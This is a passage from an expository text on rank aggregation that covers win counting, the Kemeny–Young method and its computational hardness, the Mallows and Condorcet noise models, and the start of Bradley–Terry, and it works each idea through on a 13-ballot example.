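Shah and Wainwright prove that counting wins is close to the best possible way to find the top *k* options from noisy comparisons. Each option's true score is the probability that it beats an option drawn at random from the whole list (with a half for drawing itself). Their bounds depend on the gap between the true scores of the options in places *k* and *k* + 1. Let *m* be the number of options and *c* the average number of comparisons per pair. If the gap is at least 8√(ln *m*/(*mc*)), counting wins identifies the wrong set with probability at most 1/*m*^14. If the gap can be as small as one-seventh of √(ln *m*/(*mc*)), and there are at least seven options and not too few comparisons, every method has a worst-case error probability of at least 1/7. Similar bounds hold for recovering the complete ranking, which requires a large enough gap between every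 two neighbours.

This is what "optimal up to constant factors" means here, but the constants are large. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 56. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the amounts of data needed differ by a factor of about 3,100. For 100 options and 1,000 comparisons per pair, the guarantee requires a gap of 5.4 percentage points.

The estimator did well in experiments with less demanding gaps. Shah and Wainwright simulated 500 options and compared how well their counting method and Spectral MLE recovered the top 125. Spectral MLE assumes a Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a strength that determines its chances of winning. Both methods were fully accurate when the data came from that model. When one option's results broke the pattern, only counting found the top group. Counting also took about 100,000 times less computation.

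They then used three sets of answers from paid online workers, who judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes and the number of spelling mistakes in texts. Between 17 and 40 per cent of the comparisons were wrong. Counting recovered the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE in all three sets, although each had only 8 to 16 items.

The guarantee holds whatever the probabilities that options beat each other, even when majorities form cycles, because the true score is an average win rate. The estimator therefore recovers the population's Borda ranking. If a population is split 60–40 between ABC and BCA, as in the five-ballot example, more data will make the estimator more likely to rank B first, even though A is the Condorcet winner. The theorem does not show that the majority-based Copeland score is robust or optimal.

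The theorem assumes that every pair has the same chance of being compared. An option that appears in twice as many comparisons can collect more wins for that reason alone. Dividing wins by appearances corrects for this, but not for the advantage of having faced mostly weak opponents.

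## Kemeny–Young picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements

The Kemeny–Young method compares whole rankings, whereas the Borda count and Copeland's rule give each option a score and sort the scores. For each possible ranking, Kemeny–Young adds up the Kendall distances to all the ballots. It returns the ranking with the smallest total, or several rankings if they tie. John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959. Peyton Young later worked out its main properties and showed that, under a simple model of noisy ballots, the Kemeny ranking is the choice of true order that makes the ballots most likely.

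The Kendall distance counts pairs in opposite order, so the ranking with the smallest total distance is also the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. The 13 ballots contain 13 × 6 = 78 such judgements. BCDA agrees with the 8 votes for B over C, 7 for B over D, 6 for B over A, 8 for C over D, 6 for C over A and 11 for D over A, which makes 46. None of the other 23 rankings does as well. Here are five of the 24:

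| Ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Majorities overridden, with margins | Total margin overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCDA | 46 | 32 | A over B (1), A over C (1) | 2 |
| DABC | 44 | 34 | B over D (1), C over D (3) | 4 |
| BDAC | 44 | 34 | A over B (1), C over D (3) | 4 |
| DBCA (Borda) | 42 | 36 | A over B (1), A over C (1), B over D (1), C over D (3) | 6 |
| ABCD | 39 | 39 | D over A (9) | 9 |

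The last column gives a shortcut: the Kemeny ranking is the one that overrides the smallest total margin. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves this in a few lines. A ranking that follows the majority on a pair disagrees only with the minority's votes, and overriding the majority adds disagreements equal to the margin. The minorities on the six pairs have 30 votes in all, so every ranking has 30 disagreements plus the margins it overrides.

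The majorities form three cycles, A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D, and all three include D's 11–2 win over A. The ranking BCDA keeps that result and breaks the cycles by overriding A's one-vote wins over B and C. This puts A last, although it ties for first under Copeland's rule.

Changing one ballot can displace BCDA. If one of the two ABCD voters switched to DABC, D would beat B 7–6 and lose to C by only 7–6. The Kemeny ranking would then be DABC, which overrides only C's one-vote majority over D, and D would rise from third place to first.

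BCDA represents the largest bloc poorly. It is at distance 4 from that bloc's five DABC ballots, which account for 20 of the 32 disagreements, but at distance 1 from the four CBDA ballots. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, likens Kemeny–Young to a median and contrasts it with Squared Kemeny, a variant that minimises the sum of squared distances and behaves more like an average. On the 13 ballots, Squared Kemeny returns BDAC, which is at distance 2 from the DABC ballots and 3 from the CBDA ballots.

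The contrast is sharpest when one bloc has a majority. If seven of 13 voters submit the same ranking, they win every pairwise vote, and Kemeny–Young returns their ranking whatever the other six submit. This is useful if the six are careless annotators, but much harder to defend if they have different preferences.

### Neighbours never stand against a majority

In a Kemeny ranking, no option stands directly below one that it beats. Suppose Y stood directly above X although a majority prefers X to Y. Swapping them would leave every other pair in the same order and reduce the total distance by X's margin over Y, so the original ranking could not have been optimal. In BCDA, each option beats the one directly below it, by 8–5, 8–5 and 11–2. Borda's ranking, DBCA, fails this test twice, since B beats D and A beats C.

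A ranking can pass the test without being optimal. Five of the 24 rankings pass: ABCD, BCDA, BDAC, CDAB and DABC. ABCD passes because A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, but it places A above D even though 11 of the 13 voters prefer D to A.

When the majorities form a complete order with no cycles or ties, the Kemeny ranking is that order. It is the only ranking in which each option beats every option below it.

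The argument extends to groups. If every member of a group beats every outsider, the group ranks above all the outsiders. If an outsider ranked above any member, some outsider would rank directly above a member that beats it. A Condorcet winner is a group of one, so it always comes first, and a Condorcet loser likewise always comes last.

Kemeny–Young also has the Pareto property. If every ballot ranks X above Y but a ranking puts Y above X, swapping them reduces that ranking's disagreements with the ballots.

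Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if every majority exceeds two-thirds of the voters. A single ballot can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so all three cannot have more than two-thirds support. With 13 ballots, the condition requires a majority of at least nine votes on every pair, and only D over A has that many.

### The Young–Levenglick theorem

In 1978, Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that Kemeny–Young is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. The theorem covers rules that accept any number of ballots, ignore who cast them, and return one or more strict rankings. The conditions are:

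- Neutrality: as in Young's theorem on the Borda count, but for rankings instead of winners.
- Reinforcement: as defined earlier for rules that return rankings.
- A Condorcet condition for neighbours: if a majority prefers X to Y, no returned ranking places Y directly above X. If X and Y tie and a returned ranking places them next to each other, the rule also returns the ranking with the two swapped.

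The third condition implies the cancellation condition from Young's theorem on the Borda count. If every pair ties, repeated swaps lead from any returned ranking to every other, so the rule must return all rankings. By the same argument as before, the result then depends only on the margins.

Adding a cycle to a profile has no effect on the Borda result but can change the Kemeny result. With the ballots XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the condition for neighbours rules out XZY, YXZ and ZYX, because each ranks two neighbours against the majority preference. By neutrality, Kemeny must return all three of the other rankings, so the cycle favours some rankings over others.

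Kemeny–Young satisfies reinforcement because a ranking's total distance for a combined electorate is the sum of its totals for the two groups. If a ranking minimises both groups' totals, it also minimises the sum, and any ranking that misses either minimum has a larger sum.

A nine-ballot example shows that Condorcet rules that only pick winners can't satisfy reinforcement. In a group of six, two voters submit XYZ, two submit YZX and two submit ZXY. Any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie. In a second group, two voters submit XZY and one submits ZXY, so X beats both rivals and wins. X is the only option that wins in both groups, so reinforcement requires X to win alone when they combine. But among all nine voters, Z beats both X and Y by 5–4, so a Condorcet rule must elect Z.

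Kemeny–Young also puts Z first, with the ranking ZXY, but this does not violate reinforcement for rankings. The first group's Kemeny rankings are XYZ, YZX and ZXY, while the second group's only Kemeny ranking is XZY. The groups share a possible winner, X, but no ranking, so the condition does not apply. Kemeny–Young satisfies reinforcement for rankings partly because the condition applies in fewer cases than reinforcement for winners, which the method does not guarantee.

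### Removing and copying options

Deleting the first or last option from a Kemeny ranking leaves the others in a Kemeny order, a property called local independence of irrelevant alternatives. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, prove a more general result, that every run of consecutive options in a Kemeny ranking is in a Kemeny order for the ballots restricted to those options. If a run had a better order, using it would reduce the whole ranking's disagreements with the ballots, because reordering the run does not change how its members rank against options outside it.

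Deleting A, which is last in BCDA, confirms this. B beats C and D, and C beats D, so the new ranking is BCD, which keeps the original order. Deleting B, which is first, leaves CDA, also in the original order. Under Borda, deleting A moves D from first place to last.

Removing an option from the middle, however, can reverse the order of others. If D drops out, A beats both B and C, and the Kemeny ranking becomes ABC. A moves from last to first although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C, so Kemeny–Young violates IIA. The same can happen on a leaderboard ranked this way when a model in the middle is removed, but not when the bottom model is removed.

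Clones cause trouble too, but Vincent Conitzer proved in 2006 that if every voter ranks a group of candidates next to one another, some optimal ranking also keeps them together. Peters sketches a proof in which he takes an optimal ranking, picks one member of the group at random and moves the rest next to it. On average this does not increase the total distance, so at least one choice of member must give a ranking as good as the original.

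Each copy of an option repeats the original's margins. Suppose three copies replace A, ranked consecutively on every ballot. The ranking with B first and A last overrides A's wins over B and C, and those margins now total 6 instead of 2. DABC, with the copies in A's place, still overrides margins totaling 4, so D replaces B as the winner. With only two copies, the two rankings tie. Adding near-duplicates of the last-place option has changed the winner from one rival to another, so Kemeny–Young fails independence of clones.

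### Several rankings can be optimal

Rankings can tie for the fewest disagreements in two ways. If two neighbours in an optimal ranking have equal votes against each other, swapping them leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. Two rankings can also break a cycle by overriding majorities with the same total margin. For example, if C drops out of the 13-ballot profile, BDA overrides A's one-vote win over B and DAB overrides B's one-vote win over D, so both are optimal.

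Phung and Hamel give an example with four voters and eight options. It has no majority cycle, but 10 of the 28 pairs split 2–2, and eight rankings share the minimum total distance of 35. Depending on the ranking, one option comes first, second, third or fourth. A program that returns only one of these rankings makes that option's place look more certain than it is.

### Why the ranking is hard to find

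Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and 20 in about 2.4 quintillion. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input would lead to fast algorithms for a large class of other problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such algorithms exist.

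The difficulty comes from cycles. Each pair can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin. Finding the ranking then means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes all cycles, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The translation also works in the other direction, because any such diagram whose weights are all even or all odd corresponds to some set of ballots.

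Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even with few voters. With two ballots it is easy, because either ballot is itself a Kemeny ranking. But Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard with four ballots or any larger even number, leaving the case of three open. Odd numbers are harder to analyse because no pair can tie, so the diagram must have an arrow between every two options. Researchers proved hardness for seven ballots in 2019, but three and five remained open until July 2026, when Peters and Madarasi independently proved it for three. Adding two opposite ballots leaves every margin unchanged, so the result extends to five and all larger odd numbers.

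Both proofs start from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Peters represents each point by six blocks of options, with majorities that allow exactly two optimal orders, one for each side of the division. Each link becomes two more options, which add less to the total distance if the link's endpoints are on opposite sides. The minimum total distance therefore shows whether a large enough cut exists. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol found the original three-ballot construction after about four hours of work. Peters then simplified it with help from AI models and had its correctness formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

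Even checking a proposed ranking is hard. A single better ranking would show that it is wrong, but in general there is no known short proof that no better ranking exists. Madarasi proves that the checking problem is coNP-complete, even with only three ballots. The result of a large Kemeny election may therefore be much harder for an outsider to verify than a Borda count.

Madarasi shows that, for any fixed number of ballots (three or more), finding the Kemeny–Young ranking is easy if every majority exceeds two-thirds and NP-hard if the guaranteed level of support is any lower. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as the number of options grows, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical profile takes.

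### Exact solutions in practice

One exact method finds the best order for each set of options instead of checking every ranking. For each set, it tries each member in last place and looks up the best order of the rest, which it has already computed. This works because the best order of the top options does not depend on how the options below them are arranged. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) gives a version that can return several optimal rankings. Its running time grows roughly as 2^*m* for *m* options. Twenty options have about a million sets, compared with 2.4 quintillion rankings.

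For larger problems, researchers often use integer programming. A variable *c*(X, Y) is 1 if X ranks above Y and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the constraint *c*(X, Y) + *c*(Y, X) = 1 allows only one order. For each trio, constraints such as *c*(X, Y) + *c*(Y, Z) + *c*(Z, X) ≥ 1 prevent cycles. The solver looks for values that meet all the constraints and have the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes.

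With 100 options, there are 323,400 constraints against cycles, but a solver does not need to start with all of them. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026), which studies collective rankings that may contain ties, uses an exact procedure that adds violated constraints in rounds, up to 200,000 at a time.

Settling some pairs in advance also saves time. Suppose a ranking based on the 13 ballots places A above D. Moving A to just below D gains 9 votes and loses at most 2, because A's only wins are by one vote each over B and C. So every Kemeny ranking must place D above A, which cuts the possibilities from 24 to 12. Phung and Hamel use a test that considers moving either option past those in between, and they repeat it because settled pairs make others easier to settle. They then divide the options into blocks whose order is certain and solve each block separately.

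The tests ran on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds of solving time per problem. The synthetic problems had 100 options and between 5 and 20 ballots. Only four of the 2,400 synthetic problems exceeded the limit, all with five almost random ballots. The tests also included more than 5,300 sets of rankings, with between 20 and 1,080 options, from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Again, only four exceeded the limit.

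In the size range from 321 to 1,080 options, which averaged 356 options and 15 ballots, the method took about 3.5 seconds on average for the problems with the most disagreement, including preparation. On 36 similarly difficult problems with 121 to 160 options, it averaged about 2 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for a commercial solver with a simpler division into blocks. In 2006, by contrast, some random elections with 40 options and five voters were too hard for a desktop computer.

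Despite these results, a new problem with several hundred options may still be hard to solve. Speed depends on how much the voters agree, because agreement settles many pairs before the solver starts. Still, computational difficulty is now a weak reason to avoid Kemeny–Young for a few dozen options, and often for a few hundred. Some studies compute exact rankings only for much smaller problems. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), which tests a gradient-based approximation, computed exact Kemeny rankings only for profiles with up to ten options.

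Comparisons of language models are often small enough to solve by trying every ranking. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank one another's answers to each question, which gives 720 possible rankings. They chose Kemeny–Young as their default rule because they found that it agreed best with human preferences, but the evidence for that choice is weak. On one set of questions, the average Pearson correlation with the human ranking was 0.367 for Kemeny–Young and 0.342 for Copeland, with standard deviations across questions of about 0.54. Dodgson's rule, another Condorcet method, did slightly better than Kemeny–Young on Kendall's correlation (0.370 versus 0.362).

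### Approximations

When an exact solution would take too long, an algorithm can look for a ranking whose total distance is close to the minimum. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy published a polynomial-time approximation scheme in 2007. For any fixed tolerance, such as 1 per cent, it finds a ranking within that tolerance of the minimum total distance, in time that grows polynomially with the number of options. But the running time rises so steeply as the tolerance shrinks that the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest.

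Simpler methods have looser guarantees. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei, 2025) cites a proof that a method closely related to the Borda count never gives more than five times the minimum distance. Picking a random ballot has a stronger theoretical guarantee of at most twice the minimum on average. This is because the distance between two ballots is never more than the sum of their distances to the Kemeny ranking, and averaging over all ballots gives the factor of two.

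On the 13 ballots, both methods do far better than their guarantees. The minimum distance is 32, while the Borda ranking's distance is 36 and a random ballot's distance is 35.1 on average.

A third method replaces the Kendall distance with Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each option moves between two rankings. The footrule distance is always between one and two times the Kendall distance, so the ranking that minimises the footrule total has at most twice the minimum Kendall total. Unlike a Kemeny ranking, this ranking can be found in polynomial time, by matching options to positions. On the 13 ballots, DBCA and CBDA tie under this method, with Kendall totals of 36 and 35.

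All these guarantees concern total distance, and a ranking slightly above the minimum can still order the candidates differently. The Borda ranking here is only 12.5 per cent above the minimum, but it has a different winner. A randomly chosen ballot may even place a Condorcet winner last. Approximations do not necessarily keep the properties in the Young–Levenglick theorem, so anyone who chooses Kemeny–Young for those properties has a good reason to compute it exactly.

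## The Mallows model treats ballots as noisy copies of one ranking

The statistician Colin Mallows published the model in 1957. It starts from one central ranking and assigns a probability to every ballot a voter might cast, so it isn't a voting rule like Borda or Kemeny–Young. Researchers can still use it to aggregate ballots by finding the central ranking most likely to have produced them. They have done this with many kinds of rankings, including LLM judges' rankings of language models.

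The probability of a ballot at Kendall distance *d* from the centre is φ^*d*/*Z*, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further disagreement with the centre therefore multiplies the probability by φ. As φ approaches 0, every ballot copies the centre exactly, and as φ approaches 1, all ballots become equally likely. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For *m* options it is the product

(1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(*m* − 1)).

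A procedure for drawing a ballot explains this product. It inserts the options into a list one at a time, in central order. Each new option goes to the bottom with weight 1, one place higher with weight φ, two places higher with weight φ², and so on. Each place higher puts the new option above one more option that the central ranking places ahead of it, which adds one disagreement. Dividing the weights at each step by their total gives the probabilities, and these totals are the factors of *Z*.

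Suppose the centre is BCDA and φ is 0.78. B starts the list, and C goes below it with probability 56 per cent. D then goes to the top with probability 25 per cent, and A goes into second place with probability 21 per cent. The result is DABC, at distance 4 from the centre. Its probability is the product of these three, 3 per cent, which equals φ⁴/*Z*.

### Reading a reported φ

*Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) makes the probability proportional to exp(−β*d*), and other papers call the same decay rate θ. This is equivalent to the form that uses φ, with φ = exp(−θ), but a large θ means strong agreement while a large φ means weak agreement. Some papers also call the decay rate φ. For ballots with four options, a reported φ of 0.25 could therefore mean that ballots differ from the centre on 0.8 pairs on average, or, if it is a decay rate, that they are close to random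 and differ on about 2.5. A value above 1 is almost certainly a decay rate.

The disagreement that a given φ produces also depends on the number of options, as *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns experimenters. The same φ can therefore mean nearly random ballots in one study and close agreement in another. With φ at 0.78 and four options, a typical ballot disagrees with the centre on 41 per cent of the pairs, against 50 per cent by chance. With 100 options and the same φ, it disagrees on less than 7 per cent. This happens because an option rarely moves more than a few places, which is a long way only in a short list.

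### Why the likeliest centre is the Kemeny ranking

If voters cast their ballots independently, the probability of the profile is the product of the probabilities of the individual ballots. For *n* ballots whose distances from the centre add up to *T*, this product is φ^*T*/*Z*^*n*. *Z* is the same for every centre, because relabelling the options changes no distances. Since φ is less than 1, the centre that makes the profile most probable is the ranking with the smallest *T*, which is the Kemeny ranking.

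This holds for every φ strictly between 0 and 1. Fitting a Mallows model and running Kemeny–Young on the same complete ballots therefore give the same order, or the same set of tied orders. If published results differ, at least one computation is approximate, or the two break ties differently or use different data.

The equivalence depends on the Kendall distance. If the exponent instead uses the sum of squared differences in rank, the Borda ranking is the most likely centre, because it minimises that sum. Using likelihood to decide which rule is best therefore requires first justifying a model of the noise.

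Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, found that some common voting rules, but not others, return the likeliest outcome under some noise model with independent ballots. If the ballots need not be independent, every rule has such a model.

### What the spread adds

Kemeny–Young returns only an order, but a fitted Mallows model also estimates how closely voters follow it. The best-fitting φ makes the model's average distance from the centre equal the average in the data. For the 13 ballots, the centre is BCDA and the average distance is 32/13, or 2.46, compared with 3 for random ballots. The fitted φ is about 0.78.

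With φ so close to 1, small differences in total distance have little effect on how likely a ranking is. BCDA has 32 disagreements with the ballots and DABC has 34, so BCDA is 1/φ² times as likely, or about 1.7 times. If φ were 0.25, the same gap would make it 16 times as likely. If all 24 rankings were equally plausible before the vote and φ is 0.78, BCDA has only a 16 per cent chance of being the true order. No other ranking has a higher chance, but the Kemeny result alone doesn't show how low this one is.

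### Condorcet's model

Condorcet had already described the same kind of noise in a different way. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) set out his model in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* A voter compares every pair of options separately and gets each comparison right with probability *p* > 1/2. If the answers form a cycle, the voter starts again. A ballot with *d* errors then has a probability proportional to ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*, which is the Mallows model with φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

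A φ of 0.78 corresponds to a *p* of 56 per cent, so on this reading the 13 voters are only slightly better than coin tosses. They would produce a cycle, and have to start again, on about 62 per cent of their attempts. People don't rank four options this way. Elkind and Shah call the model somewhat unrealistic in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, and say that researchers use it partly because a single number controls the noise.

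The restarts also make ballots more accurate than *p* suggests. A ballot ranks two neighbours in the true order correctly with probability *p*, and ranks options further apart correctly more often. At the fitted φ, a ballot puts the true first option above the true last one 64 per cent of the time.

### The best option may not top the best ranking

Condorcet thought that the option now called the Condorcet winner was the one most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this is not strictly true, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. An option's probability of being the best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first, so the option most likely to be the best can differ from the one that comes first in the most likely ranking.

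Six of the 24 possible orders begin with each option. Their total disagreements with the 13 ballots are:

| First option | Disagreements of the six orders | Average |
|---|---|---|
| D | 34, 35, 36, 37, 38, 39 | 36.5 |
| B | 32, 34, 35, 40, 41, 43 | 37.5 |
| C | 35, 35, 36, 43, 44, 44 | 39.5 |
| A | 39, 42, 42, 43, 43, 46 | 42.5 |

The likelihood of an order is proportional to φ raised to its number of disagreements with the ballots. When φ is small, the order with 32 disagreements is more likely than all the others combined, so B, which it ranks first, is most likely to be the best option. When φ is close to 1, each extra disagreement lowers the likelihood by almost the same small amount. The option most likely to be best is then D, because the orders that rank it first have the fewest disagreements on average.

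D is also the Borda winner. Ranking an option first adds one disagreement for every vote against it in its pairwise contests. The pairs among the other three options add, on average, half of their votes, which is 19.5 whichever option comes first. Each average in the table is therefore 58.5 minus the option's Borda score, so the lowest average belongs to the Borda winner. The same reasoning works for any profile, so when voters are barely better than chance, the option most likely to be best is a Borda winner.

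On the 13 ballots, as φ rises, D overtakes B as the option most likely to be best at about 0.85, where each comparison is right 54 per cent of the time. At the fitted φ of 0.78, B has a 37 per cent chance of being best and D has a 33 per cent chance. Such a close result shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts the model, but it shows that finding the best option and finding the right order are separate problems.

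According to Elkind and Shah, Young's argument was flawed because his calculation allowed cycles in the true preferences, although he meant them to be a ranking. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, by Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, later made the analysis rigorous, and the result about Borda still held. The paper also showed that when there is very little noise, the option most likely to be best comes first in some Kemeny ranking.

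Elkind and Shah then studied the model with cycles in its own right. It suits options that people judge on several criteria, where cycles can be real. The option most likely to be best is easy to compute in this model, but finding it is NP-hard in the ranking version. When φ is unknown, they propose a rule that returns every option that is most likely to be best at some value of φ. In their simulations, the rule usually returned very few options. On the 13 ballots, it returns B and D.

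### How many ballots recover the centre

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that when ballots come from a Mallows model, Kemeny–Young with ties broken at random needs the fewest ballots of any rule to find the true order. For a fixed φ, this number grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Copeland's rule has the same growth rate.

The proof uses pairwise votes. For any two options, the better one leads on average by at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) of the votes, however long the list is. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given pair therefore falls exponentially with the number of ballots. A longer list has more pairs, but their number grows only with the square of *m*, so a modest number of extra ballots is enough to compensate. When the majority is right about every pair, any rule that follows a complete majority order returns the true ranking.

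At the noise level fitted above, thirteen ballots are far too few to recover the true ranking reliably. The majority would put two neighbours in that ranking in the correct order only 68 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent for a single pair would take about 170 ballots.

Plurality voting does much worse, because an option's chance of coming first on a ballot falls by a factor of φ with each place in the true order. With 20 options and φ at 0.5, the true last option comes first on about one ballot in a million, so first-place counts provide almost no information about the bottom of the ranking. The number of ballots plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of options. For Borda, Caragiannis and colleagues prove an upper limit that grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so Borda may need fewer ballots than this.

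The model also makes the Kemeny ranking easier to compute. Braverman and Mossel start from the Borda ranking, which with high probability puts every option close to its true place. They prove that the Kemeny ranking is also close to the true order, so an algorithm only has to search rankings near the Borda ranking. With enough ballots, its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of options. Computing the Kemeny ranking is still NP-hard in general, but profiles drawn from a Mallows model are rarely the worst cases.

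All these results assume complete ballots, and less informative ballots can require many more voters. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, studied ballots that only mark the options a voter approves of. Recovering the true order takes exponentially many voters if everyone must approve the same number of options, whatever that number is, but only polynomially many if each voter approves a randomly chosen number.

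Complete ballots are even more valuable when some voters are dishonest or careless. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) studies a Mallows model in which some ballots are corrupt. If each voter ranks only a few options, every method's error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, whereas with complete rankings the error need not grow.

### Testing the model on the 13 ballots

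The fitted model also predicts how many ballots should lie at each distance from the centre:

| Distance from BCDA | Possible rankings | Ballots predicted | Actual ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The actual ballots cluster at distances 1 and 4, whereas the model predicts a single peak. All five ballots at distance 4 are the same ranking, DABC, which the model would produce about 0.4 times on average in 13 ballots.

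The pairwise votes fit the model no better. Under the model, the closest contests should be between neighbours in BCDA, and the most lopsided should be between B and A, at its two ends. But the neighbours D and A split 11–2, and top-ranked B loses to bottom-ranked A.

Even with the best-fitting centre and φ, the model makes these 13 ballots only 2.4 times as probable as they would be if each voter had ranked the options at random. The ballots therefore provide almost no evidence of a single shared ranking. An analyst who reported only the centre would miss this, and one who also reported φ might conclude that the voters were careless.

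More ballots can make it easier to see that a single Mallows model does not fit. If the ballots do come from one such model, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young all converge on its central ranking as the number of ballots grows. If 13,000 people voted in the same proportions as the 13, Borda would still return DBCA and Kemeny–Young would still return BCDA, and a single Mallows model could not plausibly explain that disagreement.

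### Noise that varies

The model also assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere in the ranking. Swapping the first two options reduces a ballot's probability by the same factor, φ, as swapping the last two, although people often know their favourites well and order the rest almost arbitrarily. Generalised Mallows models, which Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci developed in 1986, relax this assumption. One version builds a ballot from the top down and gives each choice its own noise level, so it can represent voters who agree on first place and guess at the rest.

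With this flexibility, Kemeny–Young may no longer give the likeliest ranking, because disagreements don't all carry the same weight. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* examines a related case, where some pairs are harder to judge than others. There too, the likeliest ranking can differ from the Kemeny ranking, and it may not even put a Condorcet winner first. It can also change with the error rates the analyst assumes. This is a drawback if those rates are guesses, but if there is good evidence for them, counting every error equally wastes information.

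### Factions and mixtures

A mixture of Mallows models allows several centres instead of one. Each voter belongs to one group, and each group has its own centre, φ and share of the electorate. The analyst has to infer the groups from the ballots alone.

The 13 ballots divide into two groups. The five DABC and two ABCD voters form the first, which centres on DABC with a φ of about 0.27. The other six voters form the second, which centres on CBDA with a φ of about 0.11. Compared with the single-centre model, the total distance from ballots to centres falls from 32 to 8, and the ballots become more than 70,000 times as probable. This improvement is far too large to come from the added flexibility alone, although extra centres always improve the fit and a split chosen after looking at 13 ballots calls for some scepticism.

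Finding the factions is harder when there are many of them and the lists are long. *Learning sparse mixtures of rankings from noisy information* (De, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2018) gives an algorithm that, under mild assumptions, recovers a mixture of *k* rankings of *m* options in time that grows as *m* raised to a power proportional to log *k*. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) uses groups of pairwise comparisons to learn how the factions order small sets of options, then combines those orders into complete rankings.

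If half of a population ranks four options ABCD and the other half ranks them DCBA, every pair splits evenly, so one comparison from each person produces data indistinguishable from random answers. Detecting the two factions requires several comparisons from the same person, because anyone who prefers A to B then also prefers C to D.

A single centre can badly misdescribe a split population. Suppose 60 per cent of voters rank the options ABCD, 40 per cent rank them DCBA, and all report their preferences without error. The model treats the minority's views as errors, so the fitted centre is ABCD and φ is about 0.75, which would normally mean that everyone is close to guessing. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, make a similar objection to any noise model with one true ranking, and name AI alignment as a setting where people legitimately disagree.

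A mixture of two Mallows models describes such a population much better, but it returns two rankings. Someone who needs one collective ranking still has to decide how much weight to give each faction, and the model's fit does not determine those weights.

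## Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce fit a strength to each option

The Bradley–Terry model describes data in which people compare two options at a time. It gives each option X a number *u*(X), called its strength, and assumes that X's chance of beating Y depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(X beats Y) = σ(*u*(X) − *u*(Y)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal strengths give each option a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives the stronger option 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change these probabilities, so the strengths below are set to sum to zero. If γ(X) = exp(*u*(X)), the formula becomes γ(X)/(γ(X) + γ(Y)), so the odds of X against Y are γ(X) to γ(Y).

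A Mallows model has a single noise level for all options. Bradley–Terry is more flexible because it can place two options close together and a third far away. It also doesn't need complete ballots, so it suits sports results and people's choices between two chatbot answers.

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments that lead to the same formula. One argument starts from an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a judge perceives each option's strength with some random error and picks the one that seems stronger. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model, and errors that follow a Gumbel distribution give Bradley–Terry. The two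 models usually produce very similar fits.

The Elo system, widely used in chess, has the same curve on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of strength is about 174 points. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results, a small step towards strengths that make that game's result more likely. Because Elo processes games in sequence, their order matters. If two players start level and each beats the other once, with the constant set at 32, the second winner finishes about 3 points ahead because the second win was slightly less expected. Bradley–Terry rates the two players equally because it fits all the games together.

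### Expected wins equal observed wins

The usual way to fit the model is to choose the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Let *W*(X) be X's total number of wins and *n*(X, Y) the number of comparisons between X and Y. If the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the results is

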